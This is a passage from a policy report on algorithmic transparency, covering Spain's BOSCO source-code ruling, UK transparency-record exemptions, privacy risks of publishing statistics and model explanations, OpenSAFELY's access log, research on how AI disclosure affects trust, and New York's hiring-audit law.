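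Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) overturned that decision on 11 September 2025 in *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025*. The judges did not dispute that releasing source code makes a program's vulnerabilities more serious, but the government's own cryptology experts had said that this was true of any program. If such a general risk were enough to refuse disclosure, nobody could ever obtain source code, and the law contains no such absolute exception. The lower court should have weighed the risk against the public interest.

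Spain's Supreme Court found that the government had not described BOSCO's particular risks in enough detail. The code contained no applicants' data. Openness could also improve security, because officials who expect scrutiny have more reason to design a program carefully, and outsiders may find flaws early enough for someone to fix them. The judges pointed out that Spain had published the code of its contact-tracing app, Radar COVID.

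The intellectual property argument failed for a different reason. Civio accepted at the hearing that copyright covered the code. But copyright exists mainly to reward creators and help them recover their costs, and the government had created BOSCO to perform a public duty, not to compete in a market. The judges added that the government could limit misuse by making Civio promise to use the code only for agreed purposes, or by requiring it to keep the code confidential. They gave these as examples and did not order either one.

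On the other side, the public interest in disclosure was strong because the discount protects people from energy poverty, the program decides without giving reasons, and any error could affect many applicants. The judges also noted that Spain had no independent authority to make sure such programs worked properly. They concluded that a description of how BOSCO was meant to work was not enough, because only the code would let Civio check exactly whether the program followed the law.

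Disclosing BOSCO's code posed little risk of gaming. The program is supposed to apply published rules about who qualifies, so applicants would learn little from the code that they could not read in the law. Secrecy is hardest to defend when a program only applies public rules, because any difference between the code and the rules is an error that the government should want to find.

### What the ruling settled, and what it didn't

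Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025) describes the judgment as requiring transparency for any public algorithm that affects people's rights. This is broadly fair, but the Tribunal Supremo was more cautious about source code, holding that transparency may sometimes require access to it. A government with better evidence that disclosure is dangerous could therefore still win a case. The judges also relied on the fact that the state had created and owned BOSCO. A private supplier that sells the same program to several governments would have a stronger claim to commercial secrecy.

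As a fallback, Civio had asked for only the part of the code that makes the decision. Civio argued in *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) that the law obliges the government to provide a partial version if it can remove the sensitive parts, and that the government had never explained why it couldn't. The judges did not need to decide this question because they granted access to all the code, so the argument remains available for a case with more serious risks.

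The ruling and CK's case deal with different needs. Spain's data protection authority decided in November 2024 that BOSCO makes automated decisions as the GDPR defines them, so an applicant who gets a red flag may also have a right to an explanation. That explanation could tell a widow why BOSCO had refused her, while the code could show Civio whether the program would refuse every widow in the same position.

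Civio won the case but was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025, and planned to enforce the ruling in 2026. It has also documented more than a thousand other transparency rulings that Spanish public bodies did not obey between 2015 and March 2025. Central government disobeyed 324 of them, and regional and local bodies disobeyed 942. A legal right to information is much weaker if a ministry can ignore it with few consequences. The ruling may still help other people who ask for code. A report from Madrid's city government treats it as especially relevant to such requests (Ayuntamiento de Madrid, 2025).

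### What British departments can leave out

Under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy*, British departments decide what to omit from an ATRS record by imagining a freedom of information request for a complete internal version. If they would release the whole record, they should publish it. If they would withhold some details, they should remove those details or describe them more generally. In the rare cases where they could not even confirm that the tool exists, they should publish nothing.

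This approach is practical because officials already know the freedom of information rules. It also discourages them from withholding a whole record because one field is sensitive. For instance, a department could say that a tool uses "information about past travel" without naming each database. The policy also stops departments from avoiding publication on some of the grounds they can use to refuse information requests, such as the cost of replying.

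The policy suggests two ways to mark withheld information. One is "EXEMPT: National security". The other explains that the department weighed the arguments for and against disclosure and concluded that details of the datasets could help malicious people evade the tool. The longer note is much better because readers can question the department's reasoning. For example, they might accept that the department should hide the names of its databases but ask why it can't say how old the data is.

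Departments should be sceptical of claims that disclosure would harm security. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (ATRS) guidance calls obscurity "a weak cyber security defence" and warns that if the information in a record would endanger a tool, the tool probably has weaknesses that need fixing anyway. This argument is persuasive for the general information in an ATRS record, but would be much less so for passwords or a detailed network map, which the template does not request.

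The guidance also asks departments to prepare for public and media attention, which it calls a risk they can mitigate. It does not list embarrassment as a reason to withhold information. Still, an official who has to get a record past the legal and communications teams may be tempted to cut an awkward but harmless fact. Requiring officials to cite a specific exemption for every cut would make this harder to do.

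When a department can't publish any part of a record, the guidance strongly recommends that it still complete one for internal use. This at least makes staff think about the tool's risks, but outsiders won't know the record exists. The government could publish the total number of these records without naming the departments, so that Parliament could ask about any sharp rise.

### Ask before signing the contract

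Many disputes about commercial secrecy concern information that a public body forgot to ask for. Even the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which is responsible for the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), had to leave almost all information about iProov's training data out of the record for GOV.UK One Login.

The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* tells public bodies to make their transparency expectations clear when they invite bids, and says that suppliers whose tools affect the public "should be comfortable with this level of transparency". This is the right time to ask because a supplier that wants the contract has a reason to agree. Once the tool is running, an official may have to rely on persuasion. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* guidance recommends walking a reluctant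 supplier through the template to show that it requires only general information, but the supplier can still refuse.

The invented council could put these terms in its contract:

- The council may publish the supplier's name, the price, the purpose of the tool and its error rates.
- The supplier will test the tool on different groups of claimants, and test it again after every major update.
- If a claimant challenges a decision, the supplier will answer the council's questions within ten working days.
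- The council's auditors may examine the code and the training data in confidence.
- The supplier will mark the particular passages it considers secret and give a reason for each.

The third term matters because a council cannot explain a decision it does not understand. The last stops a supplier from marking every page confidential. These terms may raise the price or put off some bidders, and a small council may struggle to negotiate them with a large technology company. Councils would have more bargaining power if they agreed on standard terms. They could then refuse to buy tools from suppliers that rejected those terms, at least for decisions about benefits or housing.

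The government became clearer about companies' access to health data in the NHS COVID-19 Data Store only under threat of a lawsuit. Standard publication terms agreed at the start would have made it harder to treat the companies' role as a secret, though they would not have settled every argument about the project.

### Showing secrets to a few people

Some details should be open to scrutiny without being published. Under restricted disclosure, an organisation gives them only to a regulator, court, auditor or vetted researcher. The council could do this with the £20 threshold, and a credit-scoring company with its formula.

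The law already provides several models for disclosing information to some people while keeping it from the public. Data protection regulators can demand all the information they need from an organisation, and their staff must keep confidential information secret even after leaving the job. In lawsuits about trade secrets, European judges can limit access to documents and hearings to a small group and publish a version of the judgment without the secret passages. The group must include at least one person from each side and each side's lawyers, so a company cannot exclude its opponent entirely.

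CK's position is less certain. The Viennese judges asked what rights a person should have if only the court sees the disputed information, and listed the minimum details she might receive. The Court of Justice did not adopt such a list, and left the relevant court or regulator to weigh the interests and decide how much to disclose. CK might therefore receive a clear explanation but still have to trust someone else's judgment that it is true.

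The main drawback of restricted disclosure is that the public has to trust the people who see the material. A regulator may have too few specialists, or may have grown too friendly with the companies it supervises. Expert reviewers may share the assumptions of the people they review, as Kemper and Kolkman feared with the British pensions model. A researcher who depends on a department for access may hesitate to criticise it.

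The organisation can make this trust more reasonable by publishing everything about the review except the secrets. For the invented council, that might be:

> In May, two auditors examined every rule in our program and 500 claims it had flagged. The city's advice charities chose one auditor, and the council chose the other. They could see all the data they asked for. They found that forms sent after midnight were no more likely to contain errors than other forms, so we have removed our rule about them. We are keeping one threshold secret because claimants could use it to hide income. The auditors agreed with this decision and will review it next year.

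Residents can judge a lot from this notice because it identifies who carried out the review, who chose the reviewers and what changed as a result. They would learn almost nothing from a statement that "independent experts have approved the system". If the auditors had disagreed about the threshold, the council should have published the disagreement too.

An organisation that withholds a detail should say when it will next consider releasing it, because secrets become less valuable with time. When the council replaces its £20 threshold, it can publish the old one, and researchers can then study how the program treated past claimants. European judges likewise stop protecting a trade secret once it becomes generally known in the trade.

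## When does openness about a system endanger people's privacy?

Privacy is a more lasting reason for secrecy than gaming or competition, because a claimant's disability may stay private for life, unlike the invented council's £20 threshold. But it justifies less secrecy than people might expect, because an organisation can describe almost everything it does with data without releasing any of the data.

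### Describing data without publishing it

The council can tell residents that its tool compares their stated incomes with tax records, that a supplier can see their names and addresses, and how long the results are kept. None of this reveals anybody's income. *AI Data Transparency* (Worth, Snaith and colleagues, 2024) uses "data transparency" in much this sense, for public documentation of how the makers of an AI system used data. The study looked for such documentation on 54 AI systems that had featured in reported incidents, and could identify the underlying model for only 25. On average, those models met two of ten indicators. Among the ten were the size, sources and licence of the data. Only three of the 25 models came with any information about personal data in the dataset.

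A company can say whether its data includes personal information without exposing anyone. An organisation that cites privacy as a reason to withhold information should therefore be able to explain whose data a disclosure would reveal, and how. Some disclosures can reveal personal data, particularly counts of small groups, explanations of a model's results and copies of personal files.

### Forty-one minus forty

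Suppose the council publishes the number of flagged claimants in each ward, and one ward has 41. A second table, from an equality report, shows that 40 of them are not disabled, so the remaining one is. A neighbour who knows of only one disabled person in the ward on this benefit now knows that the tool flagged them. If a third table showed that the disabled claimant was under 25, anyone who knew that a friend was the only flagged claimant of that age would learn that the friend was disabled.

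Two editions of the same table can also reveal information about one person, because a total that rises from 41 to 42 describes one new person. Larger numbers don't always protect people. If a council reported that it had flagged all 15 disabled claimants in a ward, anyone who knew that a neighbour was one of those claimants would learn that the neighbour had been flagged.

The danger grows with the number of figures an organisation publishes. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) describes how researchers showed in 2008 that totals alone could reveal whether a particular person had contributed to a collection of genetic data. A council's ward tables contain far fewer numbers than a genetic database, so the council can concentrate on the small counts. But somebody has to compare each new table with those the council has already published, including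 tables from other departments.

### Small groups and unfair treatment

The simplest remedy is to leave out small numbers, but these may be the ones that reveal unfairness. Suppose 30 of the council's claimants use British Sign Language and the tool has flagged six of them, or 20%, compared with 5% of all claimants. If the tool treated them like everyone else, six or more flags would occur by chance in only about one such group in 300. A council that had compared dozens of groups should be more cautious, since one of them might well look unusual by chance. It should still investigate, but a rule against publishing counts below ten would hide the result from everyone who might press the council to do so.

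These are the main ways to publish the figures more safely:

| Method | The ward with 41 flagged claimants | The six sign language users | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | The council leaves out the 1 and the 40 | The council leaves out the 6 | Any sign that the tool treats a small group unfairly |
| Rounding to the nearest 5 | 41 and 40 both become 40, and 1 becomes 0 | 6 becomes 5 | Exact counts, and the difference between nobody and one or two people |
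| Random noise of up to 3 either way | 41 might become 43, and 40 might become 38 | 6 could become anything from 3 to 9 | Reliable figures for small groups |
| Restricted access | Auditors see both tables | Auditors see the figure and publish a conclusion | The chance to check the auditors' conclusion |

If the council suppresses the 1, it also has to remove the 40, or readers can work out the missing number by subtraction. Suppression also hides more from the public than the other methods. Rounding would work better for the sign language users, because five out of 30 is still more than three times the usual rate, and readers can easily understand what the council has done.

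Random noise added to a count barely affects a city-wide total of 1,000, but it can make a group of 30 look fairly treated when it isn't, or the reverse. Statisticians can choose the amount of noise so that the published results would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's record, a guarantee known as differential privacy. The council should tell readers how much noise it has added. It should add noise to each count only once and reuse the result, because a reader who saw the same count ten times with fresh noise could average out much of the noise.

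Often the council can avoid the problem by describing a larger group. If the tool flagged 160 of 2,000 disabled claimants across the city (8%) and 840 of the other 18,000 (4.7%), publishing those numbers would expose nobody. The council need not publish a breakdown by ward, but its auditors should examine one privately in case one office treats disabled people much worse than the others. The city has only 30 sign language users, so for them the council could combine several years of data or publish the rounded figure. A local deaf charity could say which option its members would prefer, but it could not consent on behalf of the six people.

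### What explanations reveal about the training data

An explanation of one person's result may also reveal information about the people whose records trained the model. Researchers usually test for this with a membership inference attack, in which someone who already has a person's details tries to find out whether that person's record was in the training data. The council trained its tool on claims that officers had chosen to investigate, so anyone who found a neighbour in the training data would learn that officers had investigated that neighbour's claim.

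Shokri and colleagues carried out the first extensive study of how explanations can help such an attacker. They examined explanations that give each factor a score for its influence on the result. A model's predictions tend to be confident for the examples it was trained on, so a small change to one of those examples rarely alters the result, and the scores are small. The scores tend to be larger and more varied for people who were not in the training data. The attacker chooses a cut-off and guesses that everyone whose scores fall below it was in the training data.

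The attack succeeded against models trained on the shopping records of 197,324 customers and on 67,330 records of hospital stays in Texas. It did no better than guessing on census data and on records of diabetic patients, which had far fewer features. The difference is probably due to how much the models had memorised. The hospital-stay model was 98% accurate on its training records but only 52% accurate on new ones, while the census model was 85% accurate on both. An organisation can easily compare its own model's accuracy on training records and new ones, and should treat a large gap as a warning.

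Some explanations show people the training records that most influenced a result. Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct almost the whole training set from such explanations when the data had many features. Unusual records influence more results, so members of minorities were at high risk of having their records revealed. An organisation should therefore not explain its decisions by showing people real past cases.

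More recently, Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied explanations like the one that might have helped CK, which show what would have changed a result. In *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, they imagined an attacker who collects other people's explanations and has some similar records for comparison, but cannot use the model. They tested the attack on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 people for predicting reoffending. Given one person from the training data and one from outside it, the attack scored the first higher 60% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On three larger datasets, the figure was only 49% to 53%. Even on COMPAS, an attacker who wanted to be wrong about no more than 1% of outsiders would have found at most 3% of the people in the training data.

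Babaei and colleagues conclude that more realistic explanations carry more risk, but their results are mixed. One method borrows values from real people, and each COMPAS profile it produced exactly matched about three training records. Many people share a profile when it has only eight features, so a match need not identify anyone. The attack did best on explanations from a different method, which alters the applicant's own data and produced no exact matches. These explanations were complete profiles, and the attack needed at least 500 of them to work at its best, whereas a sentence in a private letter gives an attacker much less to collect.

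Fraud detection may be riskier. In *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*, Gul and Homayounvala (2026) used a model's explanations to infer whether a transaction was in its training data, and were right 61.67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But they deliberately set up the model to memorise its data, and trained the attacker on other transactions labelled by whether they were in the training data, so the result is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary bank should expect.

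Organisations can also make explanations safer. Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, tested 15 explanation methods and found that they could leak up to 74.9% more than earlier work had reported. Adding noise, capping extreme values and hiding some of the numbers cut the leakage by 46.5% to 95% and made the explanations only slightly less useful. All the models in the study classified images, so the same settings may not protect benefit records.

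Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. They found no kind of explanation that is always unsafe and no defence that always works. Many of the studies changed the attack method when they added explanations, so it is hard to tell how much the explanations contributed. Averages can also understate the risk to people with unusual records, which leak more than ordinary ones. The people most likely to need a fairness check may therefore be the easiest to expose.

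This research gives the council good reason to test detailed numerical explanations before publishing thousands of them, but little reason to withhold a letter that gives a claimant two income figures and a telephone number.

### Files that contain other people

Under the GDPR, people can ask for a copy of the data an organisation holds about them, and the copy may include somebody else's data. Suppose a claimant asks the council why it has reduced her benefit. The reason is the income of her adult son, who lives with her and has never told her what he earns. If the council sends her the whole file, it reveals his salary. If it removes his salary and leaves the household total, she can subtract her own income and work out what he earns. If it removes both, she can't check the decision.

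No redaction rule solves this, but the council could ask the son for permission, or offer to have a second officer check his figure and confirm the result to her. The danger can be much greater when a couple who once claimed together have separated, because one person's file may contain the other's new address, and a violent former partner could use an access request to find it. Staff should therefore read each file before releasing it. Under the GDPR, a copy must not harm other people's rights, but this is normally a reason to remove certain details rather than refuse the whole request.

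Requests for an explanation can raise the same problem. The court's expert wanted CK to see a list of people's scores. If the list had included the facts behind each score, some of those people might have been recognisable even without their names.

People can also give away private details by sharing an explanation. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers sent their own data to commercial services, learned how it related to the explanations that came back, and then worked out other people's details from those people's explanations. In another study, researchers inferred race or sex from explanations, even when the model had not used either. A claimant who posts a page of influence scores online to ask for help might reveal more than they realise, because they can't see what the scores give away as they could with an ordinary letter.

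### Public code and closed records

OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on patients' GP records in England, combines unusual openness with strict limits on access. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford built it during the pandemic and says it can analyse the records of more than 58 million patients. The records are pseudonymised, meaning codes replace details such as names, but a rare diagnosis and a few dates could still identify somebody.

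Analysts who use OpenSAFELY never see the raw records. They write their code using randomly generated dummy data, then submit it to the platform, which runs it automatically on the real records. The Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024) explains that they can then view summary tables and graphs inside the secure environment, through a tool that restricts very large files and certain file types. Results leave the environment only if they carry no risk of identifying a person or small group, according to OpenSAFELY (2026).

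The public can use OpenSAFELY's *Event log* to see who is using the records and for what. It lists the analyst's name, their organisation, the project, the time and whether the job succeeded. One entry from September 2025 shows that a University of Bristol job on illness after COVID-19 failed. OpenSAFELY also links to all the analysis code that anyone has run. By 12 June 2026 the log had reached request number 26,291. A register of data releases, such as OneLondon's *London Secure Data Environment Data Use Register*, can show that a project has approval, but this log also shows what the researchers did afterwards.

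Thirty organisations had used the OpenSAFELY platform by spring 2026, for more than 200 projects. It supported only COVID-19 research until February 2026, when it began accepting applications for other studies (Bennett Institute, *OpenSAFELY news*, 2026). The wider service is a pilot that will run until 31 March 2027 unless the government extends it, according to *How to access the OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform*. In August an NHS England advisory group supported several applications, including one to compare blood-thinning drugs for people with kidney disease (*PAG minutes 11 August 2026*, 2026).

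The evidence that the service works well is encouraging but thin. Over 80% of GP practices had agreed to activate the wider service by January 2026, according to minutes of the platform's oversight group (OpenSAFELY, 2026). The minutes also record that NHS England evaluated the service positively in December 2025 and that its data advisory group endorsed the verdict, but they do not give the evaluation's criteria or figures. Perhaps more telling, the privacy campaign group medConfidential, which has every reason to be critical, backs the platform and has a seat on the oversight group.

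Most patients will never read the code, so Kemper and Kolkman's warning about missing readers applies here as much as to any other open model. OpenSAFELY's *Projects* page helps a little, because researchers summarise their work there and give an email address for questions. The log also doesn't show whether a study is worth doing. But it directs scrutiny at the researchers rather than the patients whose data they use. The invented council could copy this cheaply by publishing a list of every analysis its staff and supplier run on claimants' records, with its purpose and date.

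### Companies that profit from disclosure

Even a disclosure that exposes the right people can be useful to people it was not meant to help. In the United States, the Physician Sunshine Act requires drug companies to report their payments to doctors, and the government publishes the reports. *Capitalizing on transparency* (2022), by Shai Mulinari and Piotr Ozieranski, examines commercial surveillance and drug marketing since the law took effect. Bates and colleagues cite it as an example of the risk that companies will exploit what others disclose. A drug company can use the database that lets patients see who pays their doctor to find out which doctors its competitors consider worth paying.

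This is a drawback of the law but a weak argument for repealing it, because patients have a strong interest in knowing about such payments and doctors receive them in a professional role. But benefit claimants are in a different position, because if the council published payment delays street by street, a lender could aim expensive loans at the streets where people were waiting for money. A ban on commercial use would be hard to enforce, since the council could rarely prove that a lender had used the data. Publishing the delays only for the city as a whole would tell residents most of what they need to know and be nearly useless to the lender.

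### Privacy as an excuse

Organisations can also use privacy to protect themselves. For example, the government was slow to explain companies' access to the NHS COVID-19 Data Store, although it could have done so without revealing any patient's record. Bates and colleagues point out that the information an organisation considers risky may be what people most need to know about a harmful system. An official may also withhold such information out of excessive caution, sincerely believing that anything connected with health records is confidential.

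Outsiders can test the council's claim that a disclosure would endanger privacy by asking which person it would expose and what a reader would learn about them. The council has a good answer for the ward with 41 flagged claimants, but not for the supplier's price, the tool's overall error rate or the list of datasets, because these describe the council and its supplier. The same test applies to parts of a document. If an impact assessment includes a case study of a recognisable family, the council should remove the case study and publish the rest.

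The council can make its own caution easier to judge by giving a reason next to each figure it changes or withholds:

> We have rounded this figure because it covers fewer than ten people. Exact figures for the whole city are on the next page. Our auditors have seen the exact figures for every ward and describe their findings in their report.

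## Does disclosure change what people know, trust or do?

Reading a disclosure, understanding it, trusting the organisation and taking action are different outcomes, and success with one is weak evidence of success with the next. For example, a council can round a figure and honestly explain why, but the explanation only helps if somebody reads it. A reader may misunderstand it, understand it and trust the council less, or lose trust and have no way to act. Trust is cheap to measure with an online survey, so many experiments have studied it, but few studies follow an organisation to see what it does after it discloses something.

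### Do people find and read notices?

Few people read long privacy policies. In an experiment published in 2018, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 university students to join an invented social network called NameDrop. Of these, 74% used a "quick join" button to skip the privacy policy. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about half an hour to read. In all, 98% of the students missed clauses in the terms of service that let NameDrop share their data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and take their first-born child as payment. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch did not test a shorter policy, so we don't know how much one would have helped.

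A notice can also fail because people never find it. New York City requires employers to publish certain information about the software they use in hiring. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 trained students searched employers' websites for this information in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They often found nothing, despite clicking through an average of 17 pages for the notices to applicants and 19 for the reports on bias. Some employers put the information in their website's footer, and others put it in a list of questions about careers. Only 31% of the documents that students thought might be bias reports really were. A job seeker with many applications to send would presumably give up sooner.

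People who do read an explanation may still fail to spot a bad decision. In the FCA's credit experiment, people who saw the exact rule felt more confident but noticed fewer faults in the algorithm's reasoning. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite experiments in which models designed to be easy to interpret did not help people make better decisions. Experience helps to some extent, but *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (2020) reports an experiment in which even experienced decision-makers missed some of an algorithm's mistakes. A welfare applicant reading a letter is unlikely to do better, except at spotting errors in facts about their own life.

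### Explanations that raise trust

*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) compared how trust is affected when a government makes an algorithm accessible to outsiders and when it explains the algorithm's decisions. One scenario was a refused visa application, where officials have little discretion, and the other was a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. Explaining the decision had a stronger effect than making the algorithm accessible, and some of the effect extended to trust in the human decision-maker. The results did not hold equally well in both scenarios, so a department should be careful about applying them to other kinds of decision.

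*A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the study in China. Explanations again raised trust, but so did access to the algorithm, which had added little in the original study. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, therefore records the outcome as mixed. The finding that explanations raise trust looks fairly solid, but the effect of access may depend on the country.

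Even if access to code never affected trust, that would be a poor reason to keep code closed, because access also lets outsiders look for errors. Civio wanted BOSCO's code for that purpose.

Explanations can also change what people do. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* describes two experiments with a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to give people recommendations. The first had 717 participants and compared explaining the procedure, explaining the reasons for the recommendation, and explaining both. All three increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second, with 1,005 participants, tested specific instructions on how to get the result a person wanted. The researchers concluded that explanations in any form strengthen trust.

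That is good if a police force's recommendations are sound, but a force could presumably use the same explanations to persuade people to follow bad ones.

### Disclosures that lower trust

Telling people that you used AI often makes them trust you less. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments that compared people and organisations that disclosed their use of AI with others that did not. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants in total (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' adverts disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it. Softer wording, such as adding that a human had reviewed the output, did not remove the effect.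 The effect was weaker, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

In a smaller experiment, Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse where the managing director had just dismissed a colleague. Everyone saw the same letter. Those who learned that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT gave him an average trust score of 2.38, compared with 2.81 among those who saw no mention of AI, a moderate difference (d = 0.46, nearly half a standard deviation). They also found his conduct less typical and thought he was less committed and authentic. In a separate study about a manager who used ChatGPT to choose job candidates, one participant complained that "she's outsourcing her job to an unreliable piece of technology".

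These reactions are mostly to people who seem to have handed over work they should have done themselves. A benefits department that compares incomes with tax records isn't avoiding work in that way, so it might lose less trust by disclosing the comparison. But a caseworker who lets software write a refusal might lose as much trust as the managing director did.

Disclosing AI use doesn't always reduce trust. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites a study of research abstracts in which readers who saw no disclosure speculated about who or what had written the text. Disclosure ended the speculation and increased trust, although readers trusted abstracts written entirely by AI the least. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) cites evidence that disclosure has mixed effects in advertising and lowers trust in news. It also notes that the evidence it reviews comes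 only from American, Dutch and British samples.

Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing the use of AI lowers trust, but that trust falls further when a third party exposes it. This may be their most useful result for an organisation deciding whether to disclose. It favours disclosure only if exposure is likely. Suppose disclosure lowers people's trust in an organisation by 16% and exposure lowers it by 24%. An organisation that cared only about trust would disclose only if it thought the chance of exposure was more than two in three. Journalists and auditors who find hidden systems therefore give other organisations a reason to be open about theirs.

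### Is trust the right goal?

The British government hopes that its algorithm records will make people trust it more. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* describes public awareness and understanding as essential to building confidence in government and its use of technology. BritainThinks, whose study shaped the standard, had expected such a standard to increase understanding and trust only slightly, because most people are not very interested in the subject.

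The Government Digital Service lists an evaluation of the records' effect on public trust among its achievements for March 2026. Only the announcement, which gives no results, appears to be public. In it, the service says it "analysed published records" to determine how well they increase understanding and trust, and that this gave it insights for future reporting. Analysing the records could show how clearly officials write, but measuring trust would have required asking readers. If the service did so, it should publish who they were, which records they read and what it compared them with.

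Even a well-run evaluation could mislead if it counted every increase in trust as a success. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* describes a better aim, calibrated trust, which matches what a system can reliably do. An accurate account should then raise trust in a good system and lower it in a bad one. These invented scores, out of ten, show why an average is a poor measure:

| What people read | Trust in a sound system | Trust in a faulty system | Average |
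|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| An accurate account | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| A flattering account | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Only the accurate account helped people tell the two systems apart. An evaluator who looked only at the averages would miss this and conclude that the accurate account had achieved nothing and the flattering one was a great success. Few of the experiments above can detect whether a disclosure helps people in this way, because they mostly vary the disclosure and not the quality of what it describes.

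*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) is a small exception, since it also observed what readers did. It tested notices about the use of AI in news articles on 40 people. Only the detailed notice reduced trust, but readers checked sources more often with either a short or a detailed notice. A publisher might see the fall in trust as a drawback, but it is sensible for readers to check the sources of an article partly written by AI.

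Trust can still matter. People who wrongly believe that a benefits system will treat them unfairly may not claim money they need, and a good explanation could change their minds. But officials whose target is higher trust have a reason to omit the system's error rate, which they would have a reason to include if their target were accurate understanding. Trust is worth measuring as long as nobody rewards officials simply for raising it.

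### Five per cent of employers

New York City's Local Law 144 is a rare chance to see how organisations and the public respond to compulsory disclosure. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools to hire or promote people have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it, and tell applicants about the tool. The idea is that applicants will avoid employers with biased tools, and that employers will then look for fairer tools.

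An audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American officials generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The New York law requires employers to publish the ratio, but not to reach 0.8.

Wright and colleagues examined 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). The rates were much the same among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so two companies could use identical software and only one would have to publish an audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where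 outsiders find no audit report or notice and can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided the law doesn't apply or is hiding a bad result. Of the 26 employers who answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The published results looked surprisingly good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But people in the auditing industry told researchers in a related study that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. One employer removed from its website an audit that showed low ratios for two groups, and the researchers could not establish why. A company might well decide that a fine of up to $1,500 a day is a smaller risk than publishing evidence that someone could use to sue it for discrimination.

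More audits appeared later, but they were still hard to find. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for hundreds of hours and had found 116 audits in 44 reports by early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500 list of the largest American companies, although an industry report estimated that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Some of that software will be outside the law, so the gap does not measure lawbreaking. The researchers also found that many audits lacked data on some applicants' race or sex, and that tools which appeared to pass the 0.8 test could fail it once the missing people were counted. Some employers replaced each old audit with the new one, so nobody could check whether the tool had become fairer.

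DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The city department responsible had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

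There is little sign that job seekers could use the disclosures as the city had hoped. According to Wright and colleagues, none of the audit reports they found explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Employers also didn't have to disclose how their human recruiters treated different groups, so an applicant who avoided a biased tool might have been assessed by a more biased recruiter.

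The law affected at least one employer, which told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work this way, by making employers consider whether they need a tool, much as Dutch registers seem to make the officials who fill them in more disciplined. Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination.

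### Three gaps between disclosure and change

New York's difficulties fit a more general account by Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. Their subject is laws that make companies disclose what data they used to train AI, such as California's AB 2013. They identify three fallacies, each of which overlooks a gap:

- The specification gap separates what a law is for from what it makes companies disclose. AB 2013 requires a developer to state whether its data includes personal information. Someone who wants to know whether the data includes *their* information would need a way to search it, which the law doesn't provide.
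- The enforcement gap separates what companies must disclose from what anyone makes them disclose accurately. AB 2013 doesn't put a particular agency in charge, and an outsider usually can't verify a summary of training data by using the finished model.
- The impact gap separates an accurate disclosure from a change in how companies behave or what the public understands.

Food labels, a popular model for AI disclosure, have the same weaknesses. Shen and colleagues cite random samples from 1994 in which American regulators found vitamin A and C content misstated on the labels of 48% of products. The regulators later stopped checking labels by random sampling.

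The impact gap is the hardest to close because it remains even if a law is well written and well enforced. Legislators often expect consumers to close it by rewarding better companies. Shen and colleagues give several reasons why this may not happen. Consumers may not understand the information, as with American home loans, which can involve 50 different disclosure forms. They may also have no alternative. If every AI model that writes good news articles was trained on copyrighted journalism, a customer who objects can only stop using such models.

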